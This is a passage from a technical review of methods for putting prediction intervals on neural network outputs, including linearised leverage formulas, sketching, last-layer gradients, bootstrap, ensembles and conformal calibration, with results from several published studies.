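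| 500 directions in weight space | 2 GB |
| The diagonal of M | 4 MB |
| The block of M for a last layer with 500 weights | 1 MB |
| A second set of weights, from a refit | 4 MB |

### Sketching the Jacobian

Fishkov and Panov find k directions in a single pass through the data. Their program computes one training gradient at a time and adds it as a row to a buffer that holds 2k rows. When the buffer is full, the program computes the buffer's singular value decomposition, which writes the rows as a combination of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value d measuring its strength. The program keeps k directions, shrinks their singular values slightly, and continues through the data. A small addition to the penalty partly compensates for what the program discards. The computing time grows as Nqk instead of Nq².

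An ordinary sketch keeps the directions with the largest d, because it aims to reproduce M. The interval, however, depends on the weight covariance. Fishkov and Panov therefore score each direction by the penalised variance of its weight error, without the factor σ². With d² as the eigenvalue of M, this is

d²/(d² + λ)²,

which, as noted under weight decay, is highest when d² = λ.

The score leaves out the gradient at the new input, which also matters. Averaged over the training inputs, the squared component of g along a direction is d²/N. The direction's contribution to the average leverage is therefore [d²/(d² + λ)]²/N, which keeps rising with d. With λ = 1, the two rankings disagree completely about the first and second rows:

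| d² | Score | Contribution to average leverage, times N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0001 |

For inputs that resemble the training data, keeping the largest singular values would be better. Fishkov and Panov's score makes more sense for unusual inputs, whose gradients may lie along directions barely represented in the training data.

The singular values also give p*, which is the sum of 1 − λ²/(d² + λ)² over the directions. Each term is at most 1, so a sketch with 500 directions cannot give a p* above 500. If the true p* is higher, s² is too low and the interval is too narrow.

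### What the sketching tests showed

In tests published in 2022, Fishkov and Panov used 11 public data sets, each randomly split into training and test data 20 times, and networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. With ten inputs, such a network has 3,151 weights. The method is meant for large networks, but these were small enough for them to compute the exact interval as well. They also tested ensembles of separately trained networks, and dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and measures how much the output varies.

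| Method | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals | Correlation of width with absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact interval | 94% to 98% | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Sketched interval | 93% to 96% | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Ensemble | 94% to 98% | 0.07 to 0.50 |
| Dropout | 80% to 99.9% | −0.10 to 0.03 |

These ranges leave out the Yacht data because the printed results nearly repeat those for the Wine data, possibly through a copying error. On the largest data set, sketching cut the time from 5,357 seconds to 214 seconds. On two others, it was slightly slower than the exact calculation, perhaps because the two programs ran on different hardware.

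The coverage figures are weak evidence about the quality of the sketch, because good average coverage mainly indicates that s² is about right. If the average leverage is 0.05 and σ is known, leaving out the leverage altogether lowers the coverage of a 95% interval only to about 94.4%.

On the Wine data, the exact intervals contained 98% of the test outputs and had an average width of 3.85 standard deviations of the output. This is only slightly narrower than an interval that ignores the inputs, the mean output plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which has a width of 3.92. Sketching reduced the average width to 3.08 and the coverage to 95%. Fishkov and Panov suspect that the exact formula is often too conservative and that underestimating p* improves the results. If so, the sketched intervals did well because the underestimate offset the formula's excess width. Early stopping could explain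 why the exact intervals were too wide.

The correlation between width and error is a better test of the leverage, but it is hard to interpret because even perfect intervals can have a low correlation. If the errors are normal and every width is exactly proportional to the true standard deviation of the error, widths that typically vary by 8% around their average give a correlation of only 0.10, and a correlation of 0.42 requires a variation of about 37%. A correlation of 0.10 may therefore mean that the intervals are poor, or that the uncertainty hardly differs between inputs.

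### Filling in the remaining directions

A sketch sets the contribution of the directions it drops to zero. This is appropriate for the frequentist formula when d = 0, but under the Bayesian formula each dropped direction has variance σ²/λ, so omitting them can remove most of the uncertainty at an unusual input.

Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, keep the K leading eigenvectors and fill in the rest. They work with image classifiers, where the Fisher information matrix takes the place of M. (For regression with normal noise, it equals M/σ².) In the notation used here, let v₁ to v_K be the leading eigenvectors of M, with eigenvalues m₁ to m_K, and let ρ² = gᵀg − Σ(vⱼᵀg)² be the squared length of the part of g outside them. The approximation is

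gᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹g ≈ Σ(vⱼᵀg)²/(mⱼ + λ) + ½ρ²[1/λ + 1/(m_K + λ)].

The remaining eigenvalues of M lie between 0 and m_K, so the exact multiplier of ρ² lies between 1/(m_K + λ) and 1/λ. The approximation uses the midpoint, and its error is at most

½ρ²[1/λ − 1/(m_K + λ)].

The user can compute this bound for every input, and it is zero if m_K is zero. The discarded part of the spectrum enters only through the length of the component of g outside the span of the kept eigenvectors, so the user does not need the discarded eigenvectors themselves.

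Nilsen and colleagues used 1,500 eigenvectors for a digit classifier with 93,322 weights. These take up 0.56 GB, compared with 35 GB for the full matrix. On ordinary test images, the gradients were close to zero along directions with small eigenvalues, so most of the uncertainty came from the leading eigenvectors. For an image unlike the training digits, the uncertainty levelled off after about 600 eigenvectors when the remaining directions were filled in, and it exceeded that of every training image. Without them, it was still too low at 1,500 eigenvectors. However, the uncertainty added by the remaining directions depends on λ.

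They also compared the Hessian with a matrix built, like M, from products of gradients. Across 16 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian varied greatly and some were negative, even with a penalty. The eigenvalues of the gradient-based matrix were stable. After they replaced the unreliable Hessian eigenvalues, the two matrices and the sandwich covariance gave almost identical rankings of the images by uncertainty, but different absolute uncertainties. The rankings are good enough for picking out doubtful images, but an interval requires accurate absolute uncertainties.

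### A diagonal matrix from the optimiser

The cheapest matrix to obtain is one that training has already computed. For each weight j, the Adam optimiser keeps a running average νⱼ of the squared gradient of the loss. Schmitt and colleagues reuse these averages in place of the diagonal of M. Their simplest version computes

(1/N) Σ gⱼ²/(νⱼ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It needs no extra pass through the training data, and each new input costs one gradient calculation.

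The result needs rescaling before it can serve as a variance. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors over a batch of B points, and the residuals are about as large as the noise, νⱼ is roughly Bσ²Mⱼⱼ/N. The formula then gives Σ(gⱼ²/Mⱼⱼ)/(Bσ²), while the variance from a diagonal M is σ²Σ(gⱼ²/Mⱼⱼ). Multiplying by Bσ⁴ corrects the scale, or the user can fit the scale on held-out data. Rescaling does not remove the error from ignoring correlations between weights, which in the six-point example made the leverage too high among the data and too low far from them.

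Schmitt and colleagues tested a diagonal matrix on GraphCast, a network that predicts global weather six hours ahead and reuses its output as input for longer forecasts. They retrained a smaller version, with half the layers and a grid spacing of 4 degrees instead of 0.25, and also a convolutional network. For each network, they defined 126 quantities calculated from its forecasts, such as rainfall in a capital city or the cube of the wind speed, which indicates a wind turbine's output.

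The linearised method works well for derived quantities because only g changes from one quantity to the next. The matrix stays the same, since it depends only on how the network was trained. For a forecast five days ahead, g comes from differentiating through 20 successive runs of the network. The linear approximation then has to hold for all 20 runs together, which is a stronger requirement than for a single run.

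On data from 2018 to 2021, ensembles of ten networks gave the best uncertainty estimates on average, and the gradient method took the least computation. The gradient method came close to the ensembles on all three measures, which included the correlation with the absolute error and the likelihood of the observations. Rescaling each layer's contribution with a little validation data improved the gradient method.

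The experiment did not test the interval formula itself or measure the coverage of any t-interval. Schmitt and colleagues computed the likelihood using a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, with variance α + β times the estimate. They fitted α and β on data from 2014 to 2017; α stands in for the noise variance and β corrects the scale of the weight uncertainty. They also chose ε separately for each quantity from powers of ten between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁹. At the top of that range, ε is much larger than νⱼ, so the estimate is proportional to gᵀg and no longer uses the training gradients. The results therefore support a tuned gradient-based score, but not specifically σ²gᵀM⁻¹g.

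### Last-layer gradients

Another way to shrink M is to treat all the weights before the last layer as fixed. The output of most regression networks is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, so the gradient with respect to the last-layer weights is the list of those values. The network is exactly linear in these weights, so the calculation reduces to linear regression on the hidden values.

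*A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks* (Bigi, Chong and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula from how strongly the training data constrain a prediction. Suppose we force the output at x to move by Δ and adjust the weights to keep half the sum of squared errors as small as possible. In the linear approximation, this quantity rises by Δ²/(2h), where h is the leverage. When the leverage is high, the prediction can therefore move far without making the fit to the data much worse. The paper then restricts the calculation to the last layer's weights, because the full matrix is too large to store, and justifies this by the similarity between very wide networks and Gaussian processes.

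Restricting the calculation to the last layer never increases the leverage, because adding the earlier layers back contributes a term that cannot be negative, by Malmström and colleagues' theorem on added weights. In the six-point example a·tanh(bx), the last layer has the single weight a, and the leverage from that weight alone is tanh²(x)/3.446.

| x | Leverage, both weights | Leverage, last layer only |
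|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.251 | 0.168 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.270 |
| 10 | 0.887 | 0.290 |

At x = 10, a confidence interval computed from the last layer alone would be 43% too narrow. Multiplying every last-layer leverage by a constant would not correct the error, because the ratio of full to last-layer leverage in the table ranges from 1.5 to 4.5. The error may be much smaller in a network with a wide last layer, but its size depends on the network.

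Researchers who simulate atoms have adopted this method for interatomic potentials, which are networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. A simulation may call the network millions of times. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, say that ensembles scale badly to the largest such models, and that disagreement between the members correlates only weakly with the error for each molecule. They train a small classifier on the network's internal values to judge which predictions are reliable.

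*Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) starts from last-layer uncertainties for MACE-MP-0, a general-purpose potential, and trains a small network to rescale each atom's uncertainty according to its surroundings. The paper reports order-of-magnitude improvements in the correlation between uncertainty and error, which suggests that the last-layer leverage alone was often a poor guide. The rescaling removes any formal guarantee of coverage.

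In *EPIC*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent comparison, which covers 79,020 crystal structures. Their own method trains the network to output an uncertainty for the energy. For the forces, it combines this uncertainty with a last-layer formula of the form gᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹g, where g now describes how the force responds to the last-layer weights. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error.

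| Method | Energy | Forces | Milliseconds per structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer gradients | 0.22 | 0.60 | 3.65 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.41 | 0.75 | 17.82 |
| EPIC | 0.46 | 0.66 | 3.84 |

Last-layer gradients took a fifth of the ensemble's time and ranked the force errors moderately well, but they did much worse on energies. The absolute scale came from separate calibration data. For the forces, Su, Li and colleagues had to multiply EPIC's raw standard deviations by about 48 and add a constant variance. The resulting 95% intervals contained about 96% of the true forces, mostly because the overall scale was well chosen, as with the sketched intervals.

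### Refitting instead of inverting

Kallus and McInerney (2022), in *The Implicit Delta Method*, avoid the matrix altogether. They add a small multiple of the prediction to the training objective, refit, and see how far the prediction moves. For squared error, the user minimises

½‖y − f(w)‖² − cσ²f(x, w)

for some small c. If the weights move by δ from their fitted values, the first term rises by about ½δᵀMδ and the second changes by −cσ²gᵀδ. The minimum is at δ = cσ²M⁻¹g, so the output at x rises by cσ²gᵀM⁻¹g. Dividing the rise by c gives the variance of the fitted output. (A refit of the actual network follows the true curvature of the error, so strictly the Hessian takes the place of M.)

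The calculation needs only a second set of weights, and the refit that produces them is usually short because it can start from the first set. But each quantity needs its own refit, so the method would be slow for intervals at thousands of inputs. It works much better for a single summary, such as the average cost of a policy based on the network's predictions. On four classification tasks, Kallus and McInerney computed the uncertainty of an average cost 18 to 29 times faster than a bootstrap with 50 refits.

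The estimate is provably consistent as N grows, even with c fixed at 1. For a given data set, though, whether 1 is small depends on the units, because the prediction shifts by c times its own variance. If the network predicts house prices with a standard error of $5,000, setting c = 1 would shift the prediction by $25 million, far outside the range where the linear approximation holds. A c of 0.00002 would shift it by a tenth of a standard error. Standardising the outputs before training largely avoids the problem. If c is very small, errors in the optimisation hide the shift. In a test on a quadratic curve, values below 0.01 did badly, while 0.512 was more accurate than the ordinary matrix calculation.

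The interval still requires an estimate of the noise variance. Kallus and McInerney suggest the mean squared training residual, which divides the sum of squared residuals by N and is too low for a network with many weights. Their intervals are confidence intervals that use a normal critical value instead of a t-value.

The method also requires that training has converged, as they point out. Otherwise the refit continues the training, and the prediction drifts for reasons unrelated to c. Refitting once with c and once with −c, for the same number of steps, and taking half the difference cancels most of this drift. This correction does not help when the training data leave some weights undetermined. In the earlier example with one observation and two weights, the squared error does not depend on the second weight, so the refit would keep increasing it for as long as the optimiser runs. With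 weight decay in the objective, the refit converges and gives the Bayesian variance σ²/λ.

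## Comparison with bootstrap, ensembles and conformal calibration

A linearised interval needs only one trained network. It describes how noise in the data would move the weights around the minimum where training ended. Bootstrap and ensemble methods train many networks and use the spread of their outputs in place of σ²h. Conformal calibration works with any of these measures of uncertainty and sets the interval's width from errors on held-out data.

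### What each method varies

Dybowski and Roberts describe two forms of the bootstrap for networks. The pairs bootstrap draws N cases from the data with replacement, trains a network on them and repeats the process. The residual bootstrap keeps the original inputs and creates new outputs by adding randomly drawn residuals to the fitted outputs, which assumes that the residuals do not depend on the inputs.

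When the output is close to linear in the weights, the residual and pairs bootstraps mostly reproduce formulas that need no retraining. If the residuals average to zero, the residual bootstrap gives a variance of h times the noise estimate with divisor N, which is too low. The pairs bootstrap gives roughly the sandwich variance. Retraining adds information when the network is strongly curved, when early stopping matters, or when training can end in different minima.

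Each network in an ensemble is trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The spread of their predictions can reveal differences between minima, which the gradient at a single minimum cannot, but it does not measure how the fit would change with new noise. In the six-point example, every successful training run ends at a = 2 and b = 1 or at the mirror image, which gives the same curve. The ensemble's predictions would therefore have no spread at x = 1, although the linearised standard error there is 0.10.

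Let D be the output variance due to noise in the data, and S the output variance due to random starting weights. If the two sources act independently, the methods estimate different quantities.

| Method | What changes between fits | Variance estimated | Typical number of trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised interval | Nothing | D | 1 |
| Bootstrap, each run started at the original fitted weights | Data | D | 20 to 200 |
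| Bootstrap with random starts | Data and starting weights | D + S | 20 to 200 |
| Ensemble | Starting weights | S | 3 to 30 |

The right method depends on whether the interval is for the prediction of a single network or the average of several. A single network trained from a random start has variance D + S, where D comes from the training data and S from the random start. The average of K networks trained on the same data has variance D + S/K. Suppose D is 1, S is 3 and K is 10. The variance of the average is then 1.3. The linearised estimate is 1, the ensemble spread is 3, and the bootstrap with random starts gives 4.

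When a network has more weights than data points, the ensemble spread also depends on the scale of the initial weights, which the user or the software chose. This is because training leaves some of the initial variation unchanged, as it does in the method of Wilson and colleagues.

Calvo-Pardo and colleagues build an ensemble by varying the starting weights and switching off a random, fixed set of units in each network. They train every network on all the data rather than on bootstrap resamples. In their simulations, their ensemble, the bootstrap and dropout all had coverage close to nominal for 95% and 99% intervals. For 90% intervals, their ensemble did best.

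### The dispute over the bootstrap

In 1996 Tibshirani compared standard errors from linearisation, the sandwich formula and the bootstrap on several examples. The bootstrap performed best, partly because it captured variation due to the starting weights. Dybowski and Roberts add that linearisation requires inverting the Hessian, which can fail.

Rivals and Personnaz answered that this extra variation was a flaw. If the user trains only once on each resample, some runs end in poor minima and inflate the variance. They say this error did not show up in the comparison for two of Tibshirani's examples because the reference variance also came from single trainings and was inflated too.

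Whether the interval should include S depends on the training procedure. For a user who trains once from a random start, S is part of the prediction error and belongs in the interval. Rivals and Personnaz keep the best of several runs, which removes most of S, so an interval for their prediction should leave it out. Applying their procedure to a bootstrap with 100 resamples and 5 to 30 runs for each would require 500 to 3,000 trainings.

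They also tested the bootstrap without random starts, on their network with seven weights and 50 data points. They drew 300 resamples and trained on each twice, starting once from the true weights and once from the weights fitted to the full data. The bootstrap variance was still far from the reference, whereas the linearised estimate was accurate. Increasing the number of resamples to 1,000 did not help, as expected, because the random error in a variance from 300 resamples is only about 8%.

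One possible reason is that the pairs bootstrap sometimes omits points that constrain the curve. In the six-point example, 9% of resamples contain neither x = 2 nor x = −2. Removing those two points raises the leverage at x = 10 from 0.887 to 14.9. Repeated copies of the inner points would lower this leverage somewhat, but a few such resamples could still account for most of the bootstrap variance.

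According to Rivals and Personnaz, Heskes claims that the bootstrap is especially suitable for small data sets. The result weakens that claim, but it comes from one network and one data set, so it cannot show how often the bootstrap fails.

### Other early tests

Heskes's experiment, described earlier, did not include a linearised interval, so it does not show how bootstrap and linearised intervals compare. Its data had few inputs near zero and none below −1 or above 1. The bootstrap intervals widened in all these regions. The simpler method ignored uncertainty in the fit, and its intervals stayed nearly constant in width beyond the data.

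Heskes takes the multiplier for the interval from a t-table, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of networks. With the 25 networks in this experiment, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.06. Training more networks lowers it towards 1.96, even if the data set stays the same. This t-value allows for error from using a small ensemble, whereas the one in the linearised interval allows for error in s².

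*Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks*, a conference paper by Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray, included linearised variances. It preceded a 2001 journal article with the same title. The artificial data had five inputs and noise with a standard deviation from about 0.05 to 2.05, with 120 training points and 10,000 test points. Three versions of the data had extra training points where the noise was low, average or high. A fourth data set contained measurements of paper curl from a paper mill, with 369 training cases and 185 test cases.

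One study compared the bootstrap with two ways of learning the noise variance, maximum likelihood and an approximate Bayesian method. The latter two used linearisation to estimate the weight uncertainty. Every method used committees of 20 networks, and the intervals were the prediction plus or minus two standard deviations.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Coverage above 95% on every data set |
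| Bootstrap or Bayesian | Best coverage when extra data lay in regions of low or average noise |
| Maximum likelihood or Bayesian | Best coverage for extra data in noisy regions, and for paper curl |
| Bayesian compared with maximum likelihood | Better coverage, but much longer training |
| Bootstrap compared with maximum likelihood | Test error 2.5% lower on average |

The linearised methods in this study were hybrids of linearisation and ensembling. Their total variance was the average variance of the 20 networks plus the spread of the networks' predictions, so it also captured differences between minima. The results therefore give little evidence about a linearised interval from a single fit. Replacing the exact Hessian with a matrix built from gradients, like M, raised coverage slightly and caused no significant deterioration.

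Forecasting several steps ahead is harder because each prediction becomes an input to the next. Dadhe and Engell (2005), in *Assessing the Predictions of Dynamic Neural Networks*, warn that linearised intervals may then be too narrow and have large coverage errors. They attribute this to neglected weight uncertainty and non-normal errors. The leverage term accounts for weight uncertainty but not for non-normal errors.

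Their simulation compared bootstrap methods on a model of a biochemical reactor, with 200 training points and 199 resamples. It did not include a linearised interval either. With normal noise, a bootstrap that kept the fitted weights fixed had 91.1% coverage at five steps and 89.9% at twenty, against a target of 95%. Retraining the network on each simulated series raised coverage to 95.6% and 92.0%.

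The rule for turning simulated forecasts into an interval mattered even more at twenty steps with noise drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions. Taking the limits directly from the simulated forecasts gave 98.2% coverage, while reflecting those limits around the point forecast, another standard bootstrap rule, gave 88.3%. A bootstrap that avoids linearisation can therefore still miss its nominal coverage by several percentage points.

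### Replacing the t-value with a ranked error

Split conformal calibration corrects the overall width of an interval using data that played no part in training. The user sets aside n calibration points, fits the network to the rest, and calculates a score for each calibration point:

|y − f(x, w)| / (s√(1 + h)).

The user then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, the multiplier Q is the score with rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration points, this is the 95th smallest score. The prediction interval at a new input is

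f(x, w) ± Q · s · √(1 + h).

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Suppose the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one population. The new point's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among the 99 calibration scores and itself. The interval contains the new observation exactly when its score is among the 95 smallest, which happens with probability 95%. If scores can tie, coverage is at least 95%.

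The argument works for any fixed network, however poor, and any positive measure of width. It does not require normal noise, low curvature or a large N. The interval does not depend on s, so the user does not need to count degrees of freedom. If s is half of σ, for example, the scores and Q double, which cancels the error. The penalty λ still matters if it enters h.

With fewer than 19 calibration points, the rank required for 95% coverage exceeds the number of points, so the conformal interval is infinitely wide. Even with enough points, the guarantee is for coverage averaged over calibration sets. Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2019), in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, distinguish this average from coverage given the data the user actually has. For continuous scores, coverage given the data has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around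 95% with 99 calibration points, and about 0.7 with 1,000.

### Coverage at particular inputs

Average coverage can hide large differences in coverage between inputs, as in the earlier example where the noise was low for half the inputs and high for the other half. Conformal calibration also leaves the interval centred on the fitted output, so most misses can still fall on one side if the noise is skewed.

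The guarantee also fails if new inputs come from a different population. If the formula understates weight variance by a factor of four, calibration inputs with a calculated leverage of 0.01 have a true leverage of 0.04, and calibration increases the multiplier only from 1.96 to 1.99. At an unusual input with a calculated leverage of 1, the true leverage is 4, and the interval contains 79% of new observations if the noise is normal.

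An interval of constant width would do worse, with 63% coverage at that input. After calibration sets the overall scale, the gradient still determines the relative widths. The ratio of the interval widths at two inputs equals the ratio of their values of √(1 + h), and this ratio is close to 1 when both inputs are ordinary.

*CLAPS* applies split conformal calibration to the last-layer formula with learned noise variances described earlier. In tests on real data, coverage was close to the 90% target, and the intervals were only modestly narrower than those of the same network without the leverage term.

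An ensemble can also supply the relative widths. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) does this for a network that imitates simulations of nuclear fusion. Its conformal intervals became narrower as the ensemble grew from 3 networks to 30, but when the model predicted well, the improvement levelled off after about 10 networks. All the conformal methods it compared reached the desired coverage.

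### Full conformal prediction without retraining

Split conformal calibration leaves less data for training, while full conformal prediction uses all the data for both fitting and calibration. The user adds the new input to the training set with a candidate value for its output, retrains, and ranks the new residual among the others. A candidate belongs in the prediction set if its residual is not unusually large. Doing this exactly would require a separate training run for every candidate at every new input.

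Tailor and colleagues use linearisation to avoid the retraining. Let e be the candidate output minus the current prediction, and let A be (M + λI)⁻¹, with h = gᵀAg. Adding the candidate moves the weights by approximately

Ag · e/(1 + h).

This raises the prediction at the new input by he/(1 + h), so the residual there falls from e to e/(1 + h). At training point i, the residual changes from rᵢ to

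rᵢ − gᵢᵀAg · e/(1 + h).

Every residual is therefore a linear function of the candidate output. The ranking can change only where the absolute value of the new residual equals that of a training residual. The program finds these points by algebra and sorts them instead of trying a grid of candidates.

Tailor and colleagues got the best results after dividing each residual by the square root of one minus its leverage in the enlarged data set. For the new point, that leverage is h/(1 + h), and the score becomes

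[|e|/(1 + h)] / √[1/(1 + h)] = |e|/√(1 + h).

This is the earlier split conformal score, apart from the constant s. If the candidate hardly affects the training residuals, the interval is approximately the prediction plus or minus √(1 + h) times a ranked value of |rᵢ|/√(1 − hᵢ). The leverage therefore corrects for the fit being pulled towards the training observations and for the effect of weight uncertainty on the prediction at the new input.

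Because the retraining is approximate, the coverage guarantee no longer holds. Tailor and colleagues also offer a version that restores it by training the network on one part of the data and applying the method to its linear approximation, refitted on the other part. Full conformal prediction is then exact for the linear model, but the network again has less training data.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

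Tailor and colleagues tested these methods on standard regression data. Their linearised interval is the Bayesian version with a normal critical value instead of a t critical value. Each cell in the table gives the average width of a nominal 95% interval, followed by its coverage. The third column uses split conformal calibration with a constant width, and the fourth scales that width by √(1 + h).

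| Data set (size) | Linearised, uncalibrated | Split conformal | Split conformal with leverage | Approximate full conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht (308) | 2.01, 90.8% | 4.00, 94.1% | 3.35, 94.9% | 2.39, 92.6% |
| Boston (506) | 11.2, 94.3% | 14.5, 94.6% | 13.4, 94.8% | 12.1, 95.5% |
| Energy (768) | 1.79, 92.9% | 2.49, 94.8% | 2.45, 94.8% | 1.88, 93.7% |
| Bike (10,886) | 120, 93.3% | 180, 95.2% | 161, 95.3% | 131, 94.4% |
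| Protein (45,730) | 11.2, 89.7% | 17.2, 94.8% | 16.1, 94.9% | 13.3, 93.0% |
| Facebook (81,311) | 78.7, 98.0% | 35.4, 95.0% | 33.7, 95.0% | 40.1, 95.5% |

The uncalibrated intervals had too little coverage on five of the six data sets. At the 99% level, coverage was too low on all six, with miss rates between 1.3% and 6.1%. The errors had heavier tails than the normal distribution. On the Yacht data, for instance, the split conformal interval had to be 2.5 times as wide for 99% coverage as for 95%, compared with 1.3 times for normal errors.

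The two split conformal columns use the same division of the data, so comparing them isolates the gradient's contribution. Adding the leverage narrowed the 95% intervals by 1.5% to 16% without reducing coverage, and it narrowed the 99% intervals by 4% to 32%. These gains are larger than expected from the small differences in leverage at ordinary inputs, so high-leverage inputs probably account for many of the largest errors.

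Approximate full conformal prediction gave narrower intervals than either split method on every data set except Facebook, partly because the split methods trained their networks on only half of the available training points. But the full method's coverage was less reliable. At the 95% level, it failed the paper's statistical check on the three largest data sets, although on Facebook its coverage was slightly too high.

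Modelling how the noise varies across inputs can matter more than the leverage. Tailor and colleagues also trained networks to predict the lower and upper limits directly, then calibrated them. At the 95% level, these intervals had an average width of 21.6 on the Facebook data set, against 33.7 for split conformal with leverage. On the small Yacht data set, they were much wider, at 5.85 against 3.35. Learning the limits takes more data than calculating a leverage, which is consistent with these results.

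The last-layer version also worked on a larger network that locates the faces of cats and dogs in 3,686 photographs. The network predicts four coordinates, so each prediction region has four dimensions. For a target of 90%, the plain split conformal regions had 91.8% coverage. The last-layer version's regions had 91.3% coverage and 60% less volume, which corresponds to sides about 20% shorter. Its predictions came from the refitted linear model, so better predictions may explain some of the reduction in volume.

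Tailor and colleagues did not include ensembles. In the comparisons described earlier, ensembles had about the same coverage as exact linearised intervals and often ranked errors better. However, none of those results shows that an ensemble's raw spread has the right scale.

Jordahn and colleagues found in 2026 that conformal methods reached the expected coverage, while most networks trained to predict their own noise variance did not. They also ranked the methods by interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and missed observations. Two versions of their own method, which estimates the variance after training the main network, came first and third. The coverage guarantee of conformal methods was therefore not enough to give the best combination of width and coverage.
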